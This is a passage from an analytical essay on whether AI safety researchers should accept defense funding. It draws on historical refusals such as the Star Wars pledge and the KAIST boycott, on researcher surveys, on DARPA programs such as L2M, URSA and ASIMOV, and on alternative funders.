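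The department replaced Anthropic on the day of its own deadline, so premise 1 held again. Premise 2 mostly held, since the new suppliers offered general-purpose models for the same classified networks. But Claude wasn't fully replaceable. The government gave itself six months to phase Claude out. In April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

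The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. The replacements accepted weaker written limits on autonomous weapons, and Google accepted weaker limits on surveillance as well. But there is no public evidence that the replacements test their models less thoroughly or hide more flaws. The department and its cloud providers ran their own tests on every new version of Claude before approving it. If they do the same for other models, the buyer's standards matter as well as the supplier's.

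Premise 4 clearly failed, but not all the other consequences favored Anthropic. Its refusal may have won OpenAI better terms, and it led competitors to oppose the government in court. But it also led to a ruling that the department can use against the next supplier that insists on limits.

If a small research lab quietly refused, it would cause few of these effects. But an original research project is harder to replace than an AI model with several competitors.

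## Can a refusal change what other people do?

A research lab that declines a grant won't get the attention Anthropic got, but its refusal may still change what other people do. Colleagues may take it as a warning about the program. If many of them refuse too, a norm can form, and then even researchers with no opinion of the program stay away because their peers expect it. The agency may have to search longer or pay more. Officials may also offer better terms to win people back, though in Japan the main concession came too late for refusals to deserve much credit. In the formula for $\Delta$, these effects are all part of $S$, the net effect of refusing on other people.

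### What colleagues learn from a refusal

Suppose Maya, who runs a respected AI control lab, turns down a $3 million award. A colleague elsewhere wonders whether she thinks the program is dangerous, and starts at even odds. By Bayes' rule, the colleague should multiply those odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{refuses in this way} \mid \text{thinks it dangerous})}{P(\text{refuses in this way} \mid \text{doesn't})}$$

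People quietly decline awards for many reasons, such as paperwork or a shortage of students. If 60% of researchers who think the program dangerous would decline quietly, and 30% of those who don't would do the same, the ratio is 2 and the colleague should be 67% confident. Suppose instead that Maya announces her refusal, publishes her reasons and has to shrink her lab. Perhaps 20% of those who think the program dangerous would go that far, but only 1% of the others. The ratio is then 20, and the colleague should be 95% confident.

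Maya's refusal is believable because few people give up $3 million to express an opinion they don't hold. Her explanation also lets colleagues check her reasons and see whether they apply to their own projects. But the 95% is confidence about what Maya thinks, and she may be wrong. If ten colleagues refuse because she did, their refusals add very little evidence that she is right.

In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a $1,000-a-day place on an advisory panel for "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defense plan, because he had concluded that nobody could build a shield worth trusting. According to Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988), a magazine issue that opposes military research, Parnas had experience with computer-controlled weapons, shared Reagan's goal, and said there was nothing he would rather work on than making nuclear weapons obsolete.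 A general dislike of defense work couldn't explain his resignation, so other engineers had good reason to take his technical objection seriously.

Benjamin Kuipers refused military funding for different reasons. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, and became a Quaker in 1975 while studying AI at MIT. He worked out how a robot could build a map of its surroundings from its sensors, and DARPA paid for a further year of research after his PhD. Then, as Mackenzie recounts in *A Focus on Trust*, he found that the only available sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he decided never to take military money again.

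That rule covers harmless projects too. Kuipers accepted that the military funds some "virtuous research", but told Trinity News that taking the money for it wouldn't send a clear message to others. Anyone can understand a rule with no exceptions, and nobody can suspect him of bending it when money is short. But colleagues learn nothing from it about a particular program, because Kuipers would have refused a good one as well. His example is better evidence that a scientist can live without military money. He went on to supervise 37 PhD students at two universities, but magazines seldom profile people who refused and had to leave research, so his career can't be compared with theirs.

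A profession can also set a norm by voting. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on resolutions about military money, and 57% of voters supported a resolution refusing to lend Star Wars "a spurious scientific legitimacy". *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (Cook, 2021) proposed a much stricter norm for research on AI in games. Conferences would reject papers from authors at military institutions, require authors to disclose military links in their funding, and help colleagues find other money.

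Norms like these can turn into pressure. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about the goals of Star Wars, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. Pressure also makes refusals less informative, because people may refuse defense money only to avoid losing friends and invitations.

### The Star Wars pledge

The largest test of a public refusal began in 1985, when physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

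The signatories hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the program, and the organizers weren't counting on a shortage of scientists. They argued in the pledge, which the American Physical Society quotes, that researchers who took part would "give legitimacy" to the program while its managers were courting famous institutions to win support in Congress. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, said in *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* that it was important to show the public that scientists didn't think the system would work.

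Universities received SDI money despite a boycott by thousands of people. Figures in Science for the People show that, after adjusting for inflation, SDI funding for academic institutions rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987. So premise 1, that the agency will spend the money anyway, held in this case.

Officials disagreed about whether the pledge had hurt the program. James Ionson, who ran the office that recruited university scientists, had orders to get the country's most brilliant minds. When many of them refused, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. The program's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, dismissed the opponents in 1985 as a few diehards, but admitted a year later that the signatures were having "a lot of impact". In October 1987 a spokesman said the pledge had had no impact.

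The pledge probably had more effect in Congress than in the laboratories. Its organizers regularly briefed members, and Congress tried to cut about $2 billion from Reagan's request of $5.7 billion for 1988. But the program also faced other criticism. More than 2,000 scientists at government and industry laboratories had written to Congress with their own concerns, and an American Physical Society study found that it would take at least ten years of research just to learn whether laser weapons could work as a defense. A congressional aide told the magazine that he couldn't say how much of the shift was due to the pledge.

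Physicists who had never wanted SDI money also gave up little by signing. The signatures were informative mainly because there were so many, and because physicists knew more than members of Congress about whether lasers could shoot down missiles. Safety researchers have a similar advantage when they say that an AI system isn't reliable enough for a task, but a much smaller one when they object to how the military will use a system that works.

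### What people learn from an acceptance

If refusing money can discredit a program, accepting it can make the program look respectable. Universities worried about this in 1985. One university said in a statement quoted in Physics Today that accepting SDI research "in no way constitutes an institutional position" on the program. It would have had no need to say so unless people were reading acceptance as approval.

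Cook thinks military papers at academic conferences have the same effect, because they make the military's presence seem normal and help it recruit students. In five years of papers from two conferences on AI in games, Cook found 28 with military funding or authors with military affiliations, 15 of them from the last year. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia make a similar argument about basic research in AI. Neither paper measures whether anyone's attitude to the military changed.

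An acceptance is most informative when it is surprising. People learn little when a defense contractor takes defense money, but if a well-known critic of military AI joined AI Forge, colleagues might conclude that the program was better than they had thought. The critic could say publicly that joining wasn't an endorsement, but a program manager would probably mention the critic's name to Congress without that disclaimer.

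The same acceptance could also help safety research win support inside the agency. A program manager who wants to fund research on controlling AI agents has to convince superiors that it is serious science and that capable people will do it. A famous applicant helps with both. If all well-known safety researchers stay away, a skeptical official may conclude that safety is a cause for activists and fund something else. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm of lending legitimacy to the rest of the program depends on the program's purpose. The benefit should be larger in a program about AI control than in one about targeting with a small safety component.

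### Twenty teams and five awards

When Parnas explained his resignation, he admitted that it wouldn't stop Star Wars. He added that there would be no program if everyone who knew it couldn't work refused to take part, and that every individual's decision therefore makes a difference. That conclusion doesn't follow, because one refusal alone may change nothing.

A refusal matters when it leaves fewer willing teams than awards. In a hypothetical case, an agency has five awards for work on a fixed problem, only 20 teams can do the work, and the agency will fund any of them. The first 15 refusals leave every award filled, because at least five teams are still willing. Each of the last five refusals leaves one more award empty.

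The first 15 refusals can leave weaker teams doing the work. If the 20 teams' research quality scores run from 1 to 20 and the agency always funds the best five willing teams, the average score of the funded teams falls from 18 to 3 when the 15 best teams refuse. Nothing changes if the 15 worst refuse, because the agency would not have funded them anyway.

One team's refusal leaves an award empty only if at least 15 of the other 19 refuse as well. Let $q$ be the chance of this, which is the chance that the team is pivotal, and let $U$ be the value of leaving an award empty instead of filled. $U$ is positive if the project is harmful and negative if it is useful. Ignoring changes in quality, the expected direct effect of one refusal is $qU$. If each of the other teams refuses independently with probability $r$, then

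$$q = \sum_{k=15}^{19} \binom{19}{k} r^k (1-r)^{19-k}$$

| Chance that each other team refuses ($r$) | Chance of being pivotal ($q$) |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 96% |

Refusing therefore has almost no direct effect on the number of projects when everyone else in the field is willing to take the money, but it has a large one when the field is reluctant and the refuser is one of the last holdouts.

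But teams don't decide independently. They read the same news and talk to each other, so they may nearly all refuse or nearly all accept. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a scandal, and each team is 90% likely to refuse if it happens and 10% likely if it doesn't. The average team still refuses half the time, but $q$ is now about 48% instead of 1%. A researcher who expects others to react to events in the same way shouldn't assume that refusing is futile.

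The other part of the effect comes from persuasion. If a refusal persuades $m$ other teams to refuse, and each of those refusals has an average chance $q'$ of leaving an award empty, the total is

$$qU + mq'U$$

Suppose 14 teams have already refused. A 15th refusal still leaves every award filled, but if it persuades two more teams to refuse, the total rises to 17 and two awards go empty. The 15th refusal had no direct effect, so the empty awards are due entirely to persuasion. If only three teams had refused beforehand, persuading two more would have left every award filled.

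Only the persuasion term belongs in $S$. The formula for $\Delta$ already accounts for an unfilled award through $1-p$, which equals $q$ in this example, so adding $qU$ to $S$ would count it twice.

Real agencies have more options than this one. They can advertise again, as Japan's defense agency did in 2019, or offer more money to attract a reluctant team. Paying more can reduce the number of projects. An agency that planned to split $15 million into five awards of $3 million can fund only four if it has to offer $3.75 million each to attract good teams.

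Reluctance to do military work may make recruiting harder. The New Republic reported that DARPA was looking for philosophers for ASIMOV, a program on whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical rules, and would pay them far more than philosophers usually earn. The philosopher Peter Asaro said that many philosophers were unemployed, but wondered how many wanted to work for the military. However, DARPA's pay might look generous to a philosopher even if no one were reluctant. Students can also make recruiting harder for companies. According to Scientific American, more than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other schools pledged not to work for technology companies that fail to reject military uses of their products.

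### How many researchers say they would refuse?

The best evidence on how many AI researchers might refuse weapons work comes from a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics.

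Opponents then said what they would do if their own organization took on the work. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Among everyone asked about these weapons, whether opposed or not, 31% said they would resign or threaten to and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

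These figures imply that about 74% of the respondents opposed the work and about 55% would avoid it. If the 20 teams in the example behaved the same way, 11 would refuse and nine would be left for five awards. So the agency could probably fill its program even for the use of AI that researchers dislike most, and even if everyone did what they said. Few AI safety projects would provoke nearly as much opposition.

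People may also do less than they say. Saying in a survey that one would resign has no consequences, and the question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Real projects are also rarely labeled "lethal autonomous weapon". A researcher might be asked to improve object recognition in bad weather and decide that this is different from building a weapon.

The sample may exaggerate opposition as well. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and most professors don't expect their university to start building weapons. But a survey of individuals can't show how people would act once a movement starts, because someone who would hesitate to refuse alone might sign a pledge after half the department has.

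Google's decision to leave Project Maven may have nudged the Pentagon toward its first ethical principles for AI. Zhang and colleagues also asked about this decision, and 59% of respondents supported it while only 9% opposed it. A researcher who turns down similar work can therefore expect more approval than criticism from colleagues. That makes refusing easier, but it also makes a refusal less persuasive as a signal, because the researcher risks less by it.

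### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018 AI researchers tried withholding collaboration, rather than their labor, from the South Korean university KAIST. That February KAIST had opened a research center for defense and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to Korean reports relayed by Fortune (2018), the center would develop software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

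Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST in early March what the center was doing and got no answer. He then organized the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). More than 50 researchers from around the world signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Kuipers. They said they wouldn't visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until its president promised that the center would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

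KAIST's president quickly wrote to the signatories that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots". He promised that it would not do research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh at first complained that KAIST had left some questions unanswered, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*. But he accepted the promise after consulting the other signatories, and the boycott was over by April 6, two days after the letter's planned release (Crowder, 2018).

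The boycott had advantages that someone refusing a grant usually lacks. None of the signatories was competing for the center's money, so nobody could take their place by accepting it. KAIST could have hired other engineers, but it couldn't easily have replaced a visitor of Hinton's standing. The signatories also asked for one specific thing, which KAIST could agree to without giving up much. They gave up almost nothing themselves, since the threat worked before they had to carry it out.

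It is less clear how much KAIST gave up. The Discover headline *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* suggests that the threat ended a weapons project. But The Korea Times (2018) listed the center's four main tasks as navigation for an unmanned submarine, a command system, aviation training and object tracking. KAIST could have continued all four and kept its word, provided that people stayed in control of any weapons. If it had never planned anything else, the boycott changed its public commitments but not its research. The 2018 reports cover the promise but not what the center later built, and the agreement to end the boycott included no published way for outsiders to inspect its work.

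Walsh also hoped the boycott would add urgency to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which were due to resume the following Monday (Future of Life Institute, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott KAIST*, 2018). Even if KAIST's plans were harmless, diplomats could see that prominent researchers were willing to act together on the issue.

### Does refusing cost researchers their standing?

Some people who favor accepting defense money worry that officials will stop listening to researchers who refuse it. An official who needs advice on AI may prefer someone who has worked with the department and seems to want it to succeed. Many voters might also side with the official and see a refusal as unpatriotic, even if it impresses other researchers. In the Zhang survey, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3,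 while the public had given it 1.56 a year earlier.

Officials have sometimes punished critics. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered an end to official relationships with opponents of Star Wars, but he withdrew the order after heavy criticism. In 1986 Donald Hicks, who oversaw the Pentagon's research contracts, said that scientists were free to criticize its policies but that he was "also free not to give the money". The Pentagon said that he had been speaking hypothetically. Science for the People, which recounts both episodes, suggests that the most effective threats never become public.

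But these officials objected to criticism, and accepting the money doesn't protect a critic. In 1968 several mathematicians who already had military contracts signed an advertisement urging colleagues not to do research that contributed to the Vietnam War. The military wrote that it was considering ending their contracts, and relented only after other scientists protested. To keep the goodwill of officials like these, a researcher would have to both take the money and stay quiet, and would then have less influence to protect.

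Refusing can also improve a researcher's standing with officials outside the program. The organizers of the Star Wars pledge lost any chance to influence the program from inside, but members of Congress wanted to hear from them partly because they weren't on its payroll. Losing inside influence is more serious for a researcher who can best influence a program through a single program manager, especially on a technical question that Congress will never discuss.

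Early-career researchers have the most to lose, because a senior professor already has a reputation and can usually find another funder. Refusals may also harm people who refused nothing, if officials come to see safety researchers in general as hostile. A researcher can limit that damage by objecting to a particular program or contract term and saying what would change their mind. The KAIST signatories did this when they told the president exactly what he had to promise, but Kuipers's rule allows no such offer.

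## Can researchers who accept the money shape the program?

A researcher who refuses defense money may lose a chance to influence the program from inside. AE Studio, for example, hoped that AICRAFT's pilots would lead to larger government investment in alignment research. In the formula for $\Delta$, this benefit is $D$, which includes only influence that depends on accepting the money. If a researcher could change the program equally well by answering a public request for information, that influence isn't part of $D$.

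The table lists the main ways to influence a DARPA program, starting with those that can change the most. The order is approximate, since one workshop may give a manager the idea for a program and another may have no effect.

| Route | What it can change | Open to researchers who take no research money? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving as a program manager | The problem, the tests, the choice of teams and the next step for the results | Yes, but they have to work for the agency |
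| Talking to a manager before the call | Whether the program exists and which approaches it covers | Yes, if the manager wants their advice |
| Early workshops and requests for information | The topic and the research challenges | Often |
| Advising on the wording of the call | The goals and conditions that every team must meet | Sometimes, through an advisory group |
| Helping to choose tests and metrics | What counts as success | Rarely |
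| Negotiating publication terms | What one team can tell the public | No |

Most of the powerful routes come before anyone has won an award, and several don't require a grant.

### How managers use researchers' ideas

Crootof (2024) writes in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* that DARPA's program managers have "enormous discretionary power" over new technologies. Crootof is a law professor who became DARPA's first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal implications of its research. A safety-minded researcher who became a program manager could make failing a safety test grounds for stopping a project, which no grant recipient can do. But that researcher would have to run defense research for a few years and persuade the director to fund the work.

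Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who studied the "ARPA model" that other US agencies have copied from DARPA, also consider the managers' freedom central to it. They think the model suits research with a definite mission on young technologies that still have a lot of room to improve, and AI control fits that description fairly well. If they are right, a researcher may need to convince only one or two officials to change a program, but the next manager can undo the change as easily.

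*Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Fuchs, 2010) examines how DARPA managers get their ideas. Fuchs conducted about 50 interviews with DARPA staff, academics and people in industry, mostly about four semiconductor technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. The managers needed a vision of where a field could go, but most of the technical ideas came from researchers.

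In the 1990s, Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles showed a manager a graph of how an electrical property of silicon-germanium changed with the amount of germanium. The graph had only two data points. The manager told Woo that "two dots don't make a program". Woo faxed a third the next day, and the manager sent a small grant. The manager also called an IBM researcher who had noticed the same thing, and gave him about $2 million.

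Researchers can even prompt DARPA to create a program. The founder of a startup told Fuchs that DARPA managers got excited when his company talked to them about its work, and that they started a program on using light to carry data inside computer chips. By then, however, DARPA often required startups to join teams led by established companies, so his company couldn't lead a project in the program.

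A new director can also change the rules for everyone. After Tony Tether took over DARPA in 2001, the share of its money that went to university researchers fell by nearly half, although the total budget stayed about the same. DARPA classified more of its research, restricted non-US citizens' participation, and tied funding to reviews that teams had to pass every six to nine months. Computer scientists protested loudly. An academic who had spent the 1990s building influence with a manager could lose much of it.

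Accepting money brings regular contact with a manager, because DARPA requires funded teams to present their results to each other at workshops. The researchers in Fuchs's study influenced which technical approaches DARPA paid for, but a safety-minded researcher may want something harder to get, such as a limit on what the military does with the results.

### Researchers who wrote their program's tests

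Funded researchers clearly influenced the metrics of Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a DARPA program that began in 2018 and aimed to build AI systems that keep learning after deployment. The teams worked in settings as different as simulated driving, drone flight and the strategy game *StarCraft*, so the evaluators needed a way to measure progress in all of them.

*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants in a DARPA program developed its metrics. Members of the funded teams formed working groups with the program's evaluators and DARPA's technical advisers. One group wrote definitions and test scenarios, and another devised the metrics. The funded teams then tried the metrics on their own systems and suggested changes during and after the program's evaluations.

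Much early work in the field had focused on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a system loses an old skill while learning a new one. The working groups also measured whether learning one task helped with another, how quickly a system learned, and how it compared with a system trained on a single task. Baker, New and colleagues (2023) report in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* that they realized early on that one metric wouldn't be enough.

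The choice of metrics can decide which system looks better. Suppose one system's tennis score falls from 90 to 80 after it learns badminton, while another's stays at 50. A program that measured only forgetting would favor the second system, even though the first still plays much better tennis.

The definition of success also kept changing. In the 2022 document, a lifelong learner had to learn "without distinct training and testing phases". The version that Baker and colleagues published a year later doesn't have this requirement.

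L2M is good evidence because the record shows which groups wrote what, and only people in the program could join those groups. An AI control researcher in a similar group might add a test of whether an agent stops for human guidance when its radio link fails, and every team would then have to take that test seriously. But the L2M researchers helped DARPA measure something it already wanted. They didn't persuade it to want something else, and their metrics don't cover when the military should use these systems.

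DARPA's Explainable AI program also changed its tests, but it is less clear who was responsible. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants, outlined challenge problems in data analysis and autonomy. DARPA planned to have every team work on one of two common problems defined by a government evaluator. After the research started, it let the teams study different problems with human users, and the evaluators scored how well each team had designed its studies. Another team was supposed to build a computational model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too difficult, so it produced a descriptive account instead. Managers evidently revise their plans when research doesn't go as expected, which gives researchers a chance to influence those plans. But a plan can also change because it failed, without anyone having argued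 for a better one.

### Influence without a research grant

Some outsiders have changed a military AI program without building any of it. DARPA's URSA program worked on using autonomous systems to identify hostile people in cities. A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics started advising the program before DARPA awarded any contracts. The panel met every quarter and gave written guidance, according to Nextgov's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019). Paul Scharre, an adviser from the think tank Center for a New American Security, said in Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that experts who raise concerns early can affect how a technology develops.

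The panel affected URSA's design. Crootof says the panel recommended making the system easier to understand and giving it an interface less likely to bias the operator. The engineers then changed the design, which gave the operator more information and more options.

The engineers welcomed the advice as good engineering and might have made some of the changes anyway, so it is harder to say how much the panel achieved. Crootof also says that concerns about misuse could "scuttle" a program, but her examples are programs that DARPA improved or started. Advisers probably have the most influence when their suggestions also help the program succeed, and much less when they think the program shouldn't exist.

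Ethics advisers have a larger role in ASIMOV, the program on whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical rules. In its call for proposals, DARPA included a separate group to advise the teams on ethics and law, and stressed that ASIMOV would develop benchmarks, not autonomous systems. Academics from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales won an ASIMOV contract, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

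But DARPA had already decided that the benchmarks would concern "military operational values", and it describes following the commander's intent as a key part of the program. A philosopher who thinks a machine should sometimes disobey its commander could argue for this inside ASIMOV, but would start at a disadvantage.

Researchers could comment on AI Forge without taking any money. DARPA and the NSF invited university researchers to respond to a request for information by June 22, 2026, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*. A response takes far less time than a year-long project, but it may also have far less effect, because a manager can ignore a written comment more easily than a complaint from a team whose results the program needs.

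Publication terms apply only to one team's work, but they can affect people outside the program. Granted AI reports that AI Forge expects teams to share their intellectual property as open source. If the program works that way, other researchers can check a team's safety claims and use its methods in civilian AI, and any military, including the one that funded the work, can use those methods too.

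### Two researchers who took the money

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, turned down one kind of military funding and accepted another. When she was finishing her PhD and doing postdoctoral research between 2000 and 2002, the only US money she could find for her kind of AI was for battlefield robotics. She didn't think reducing human involvement in war would make the world safer, and she took a job in England largely to avoid this work.

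In March 2008, however, someone approached Bryson about money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research to study cultural variation. In *Why I took military funding*, she gives two reasons for accepting. The money would improve the use of computer simulations in social science. She also believed that US military planners had made mistakes between 2001 and 2004 because they didn't understand how culture affects people's behavior, and that these mistakes had killed many Afghans and Iraqis. She writes that the first reason should have been enough, but she couldn't overcome her pacifist instincts until she thought of the second.

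A colleague asked Bryson how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson replied that she already published her code for anyone to use, so she might be affecting that anyway. The colleague protested that her own subject, the evolution of language, couldn't be used for good or bad, but Bryson had based her Air Force proposal on her own research into that subject.

Bryson's account is a good argument that research for the military can save lives, but it isn't an example of shaping a program. She says the military had already openly admitted its mistakes and wanted research that might prevent more of them by the time anyone approached her. In the formula, the lives her research might save count toward $A$, the value of the project, and $D$ could be zero.

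Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a better test of influence, because he wanted to change how armed robots work. With money from the Army Research Office, he designed an "ethical governor" in the late 2000s. This was software that would check a robot's decision to fire before the weapon could act on it. It compared each proposed attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If $O$ is the number of rules that require the attack and $F$ is the number that forbid it, the robot could fire only if

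$$O \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad F = 0$$

The software then looked for a weapon and a way to use it that would do less harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the software blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries.

Arkin's team built a prototype and showed that it worked in simulation, but the Army doesn't appear to have put it into any weapon. One serious technical obstacle was that the governor had to rely on the robot's own classification of the scene. If the robot misclassified a wedding as a meeting of fighters, the governor could permit an attack on the guests.

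Arkin had more influence on the debate. Both sides of the argument about autonomous weapons discussed the governor for years, and Arkin spoke about such weapons at a United Nations meeting in 2014. He took Army money and still supported a moratorium on these weapons until they could meet a high standard. But he might also have influenced the debate as a critic with a civilian grant. Opponents could also argue that the prototype made armed robots look easier to control than they were. If so, some of his influence was harmful.

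### How a program can change what researchers do

Widder and colleagues think the department and researchers influence each other, which they call "mutual enlistment". The department adopts researchers' ideas, and researchers learn to describe their work in terms of military needs because this helps them win grants.

New AI techniques appeared in the department's calls soon after becoming prominent in research papers. In its 2017 and 2018 calls, the department complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and in several it told applicants not to use it. By about 2020, as deep learning kept succeeding elsewhere, the department treated military AI as inevitable in its calls, while still listing many of the same flaws. Academics therefore seem to have a lot of influence over the methods the military pays for. But they can exert it by publishing good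 papers, and researchers who never took defense money contributed to that influence too.

The purpose of a research topic can also change after people have joined it. In 2016, the call for a defense fellowship program included research on connecting brains and machines to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the stated purpose of these connections was to link soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist who accepted the money for medical reasons could have ended up in a program with quite different aims.

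Widder and colleagues also noticed that many calls include what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which the funder praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. Safety researchers are good at finding such problems. A researcher who shows that an AI agent fails when an enemy tampers with its camera might hope to delay its use, but the manager may see the finding as a reason to fund the next phase. That is good if the military would have used the agent anyway, but bad if only the flaw kept it in the laboratory.

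This evidence comes from calls for proposals, which show what the department hoped to buy. Widder and colleagues selected calls for close reading and didn't try to survey them all. The calls can't show how often funded researchers changed a project or were changed by it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the more specific objection that AI safety research can lead the military to accept more danger. Nuclear and aircraft engineers start from a *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which someone has to act. They then write a *safety case*, which uses evidence to show that a system meets the threshold in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have borrowed these terms but dropped much of their meaning. Officials may then think a system has passed a demanding test when it has only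 done well on general benchmarks.

For example, suppose a team tests 1,000 times whether an AI agent stops for human guidance when it should, and it fails 20 times. A report that the agent behaves safely 98% of the time sounds encouraging. On a standard scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, however, a failure rate of 2% falls in the lowest of four levels. The highest level requires a failure rate below 0.01%. If a team sees no failures in $n$ independent and realistic tests, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

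$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so it would need about 30,000 tests without a single failure. Few research projects will run that many, and a manager who hears only the word "safe" may not know that anything is missing.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to AI researchers choosing the threshold at all. They think the public, elected representatives and regulators should decide how many deaths a society will risk, and researchers should only estimate the danger. This makes the L2M working groups look less attractive as a model. It makes sense for funded researchers to help define success when the question is how well a system learns, but their influence could itself be the problem when the question is how often a weapon may hit the wrong target.

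Their paper shows that AI companies use terms such as "safety case" differently from safety engineers. It doesn't identify a military system that the department approved because a safety researcher had lowered the standard. It criticizes Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated generative AI, for testing general capabilities instead of following established safety practice, but the department may have preferred that approach for its own reasons. A researcher who takes the objection seriously could also accept a grant and use it to insist that a system be evaluated for a specific use, against a threshold that someone else has set, with enough tests to show that the system meets it.

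### Influence or selection?

Agencies can choose researchers who already agree with them, which makes the researchers' influence easy to overestimate. Suppose a program manager has decided that people must approve every action an AI agent takes, and funds five teams that support this rule. All five recommend it, and the manager adopts it. Each team can truthfully say that the program followed its advice, but none of them changed the manager's decision.

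Let $u$ be the chance that a program makes a certain improvement if the researcher accepts the money, $c$ the chance that it makes the same improvement if the researcher refuses, and $v$ the value of the improvement. Then

$$D = (u - c)\,v$$

The manager might make the change anyway, the replacement team might ask for it, or the researcher might bring it about as an unpaid adviser. Each possibility raises $c$. With $u = 0.5$, $c = 0.4$ and $v = 10$, $D$ is 1, the value in the earlier examples. If $c$ is only 0.1, $D$ is 4. In the harmful example with $p = 0.5$, that would raise $\Delta$ from $-1$ to $+2$, so the researcher should accept. A researcher who left out $c$ would set $D$ at 5 in both cases.

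The most convincing evidence of influence would be a dated record showing that a funded researcher disagreed with the agency's plan, and that the agency then changed its mind and gave something up to do so. For instance, a manager might agree to delay a demonstration by six months until a system passed a new safety test. A comparison with a similar program where nobody asked for the test would help show whether the agency would have introduced it anyway. The change should also last after the research ends, because a safeguard can't protect anyone if the military removes it before using the system.

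L2M and URSA don't meet this standard, because neither shows researchers overcoming an agency's resistance. Insiders who ask for something unwelcome may not get it, as Alex Turner found when Google's policy staff never answered his proposal for limits on military use.

Before signing, a researcher can get some evidence about $D$ by asking the manager to write into the agreement that the next phase won't begin until the system passes a particular safety test. If the manager agrees only because this researcher insists, $D$ may be substantial. If the manager says the test was already in the plan, the program is better than the researcher feared, but the next team on the list would have to pass it too.

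## What would a researcher who refuses do instead?

A researcher who turns down a defense award gives up the money but keeps the time the project would have taken. Both affect $T$, the net value of what the researcher would otherwise do. Civilian money for AI safety has grown so fast that a well-known lab can probably replace a declined award, but a lesser-known lab may struggle because many of the biggest funders don't take applications.

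### Where else to get money

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes everything that two of Coefficient's funds gave.

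| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who could apply in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Founders of new safety organizations, and people who run training or events |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No open call |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Anyone by email, but it answers few proposals |
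| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Applicants for fast "speculation grants" |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Rolling applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No open call (mainly funds academics) |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Individuals and new projects |
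| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | $10M | Individuals and young organizations anywhere |
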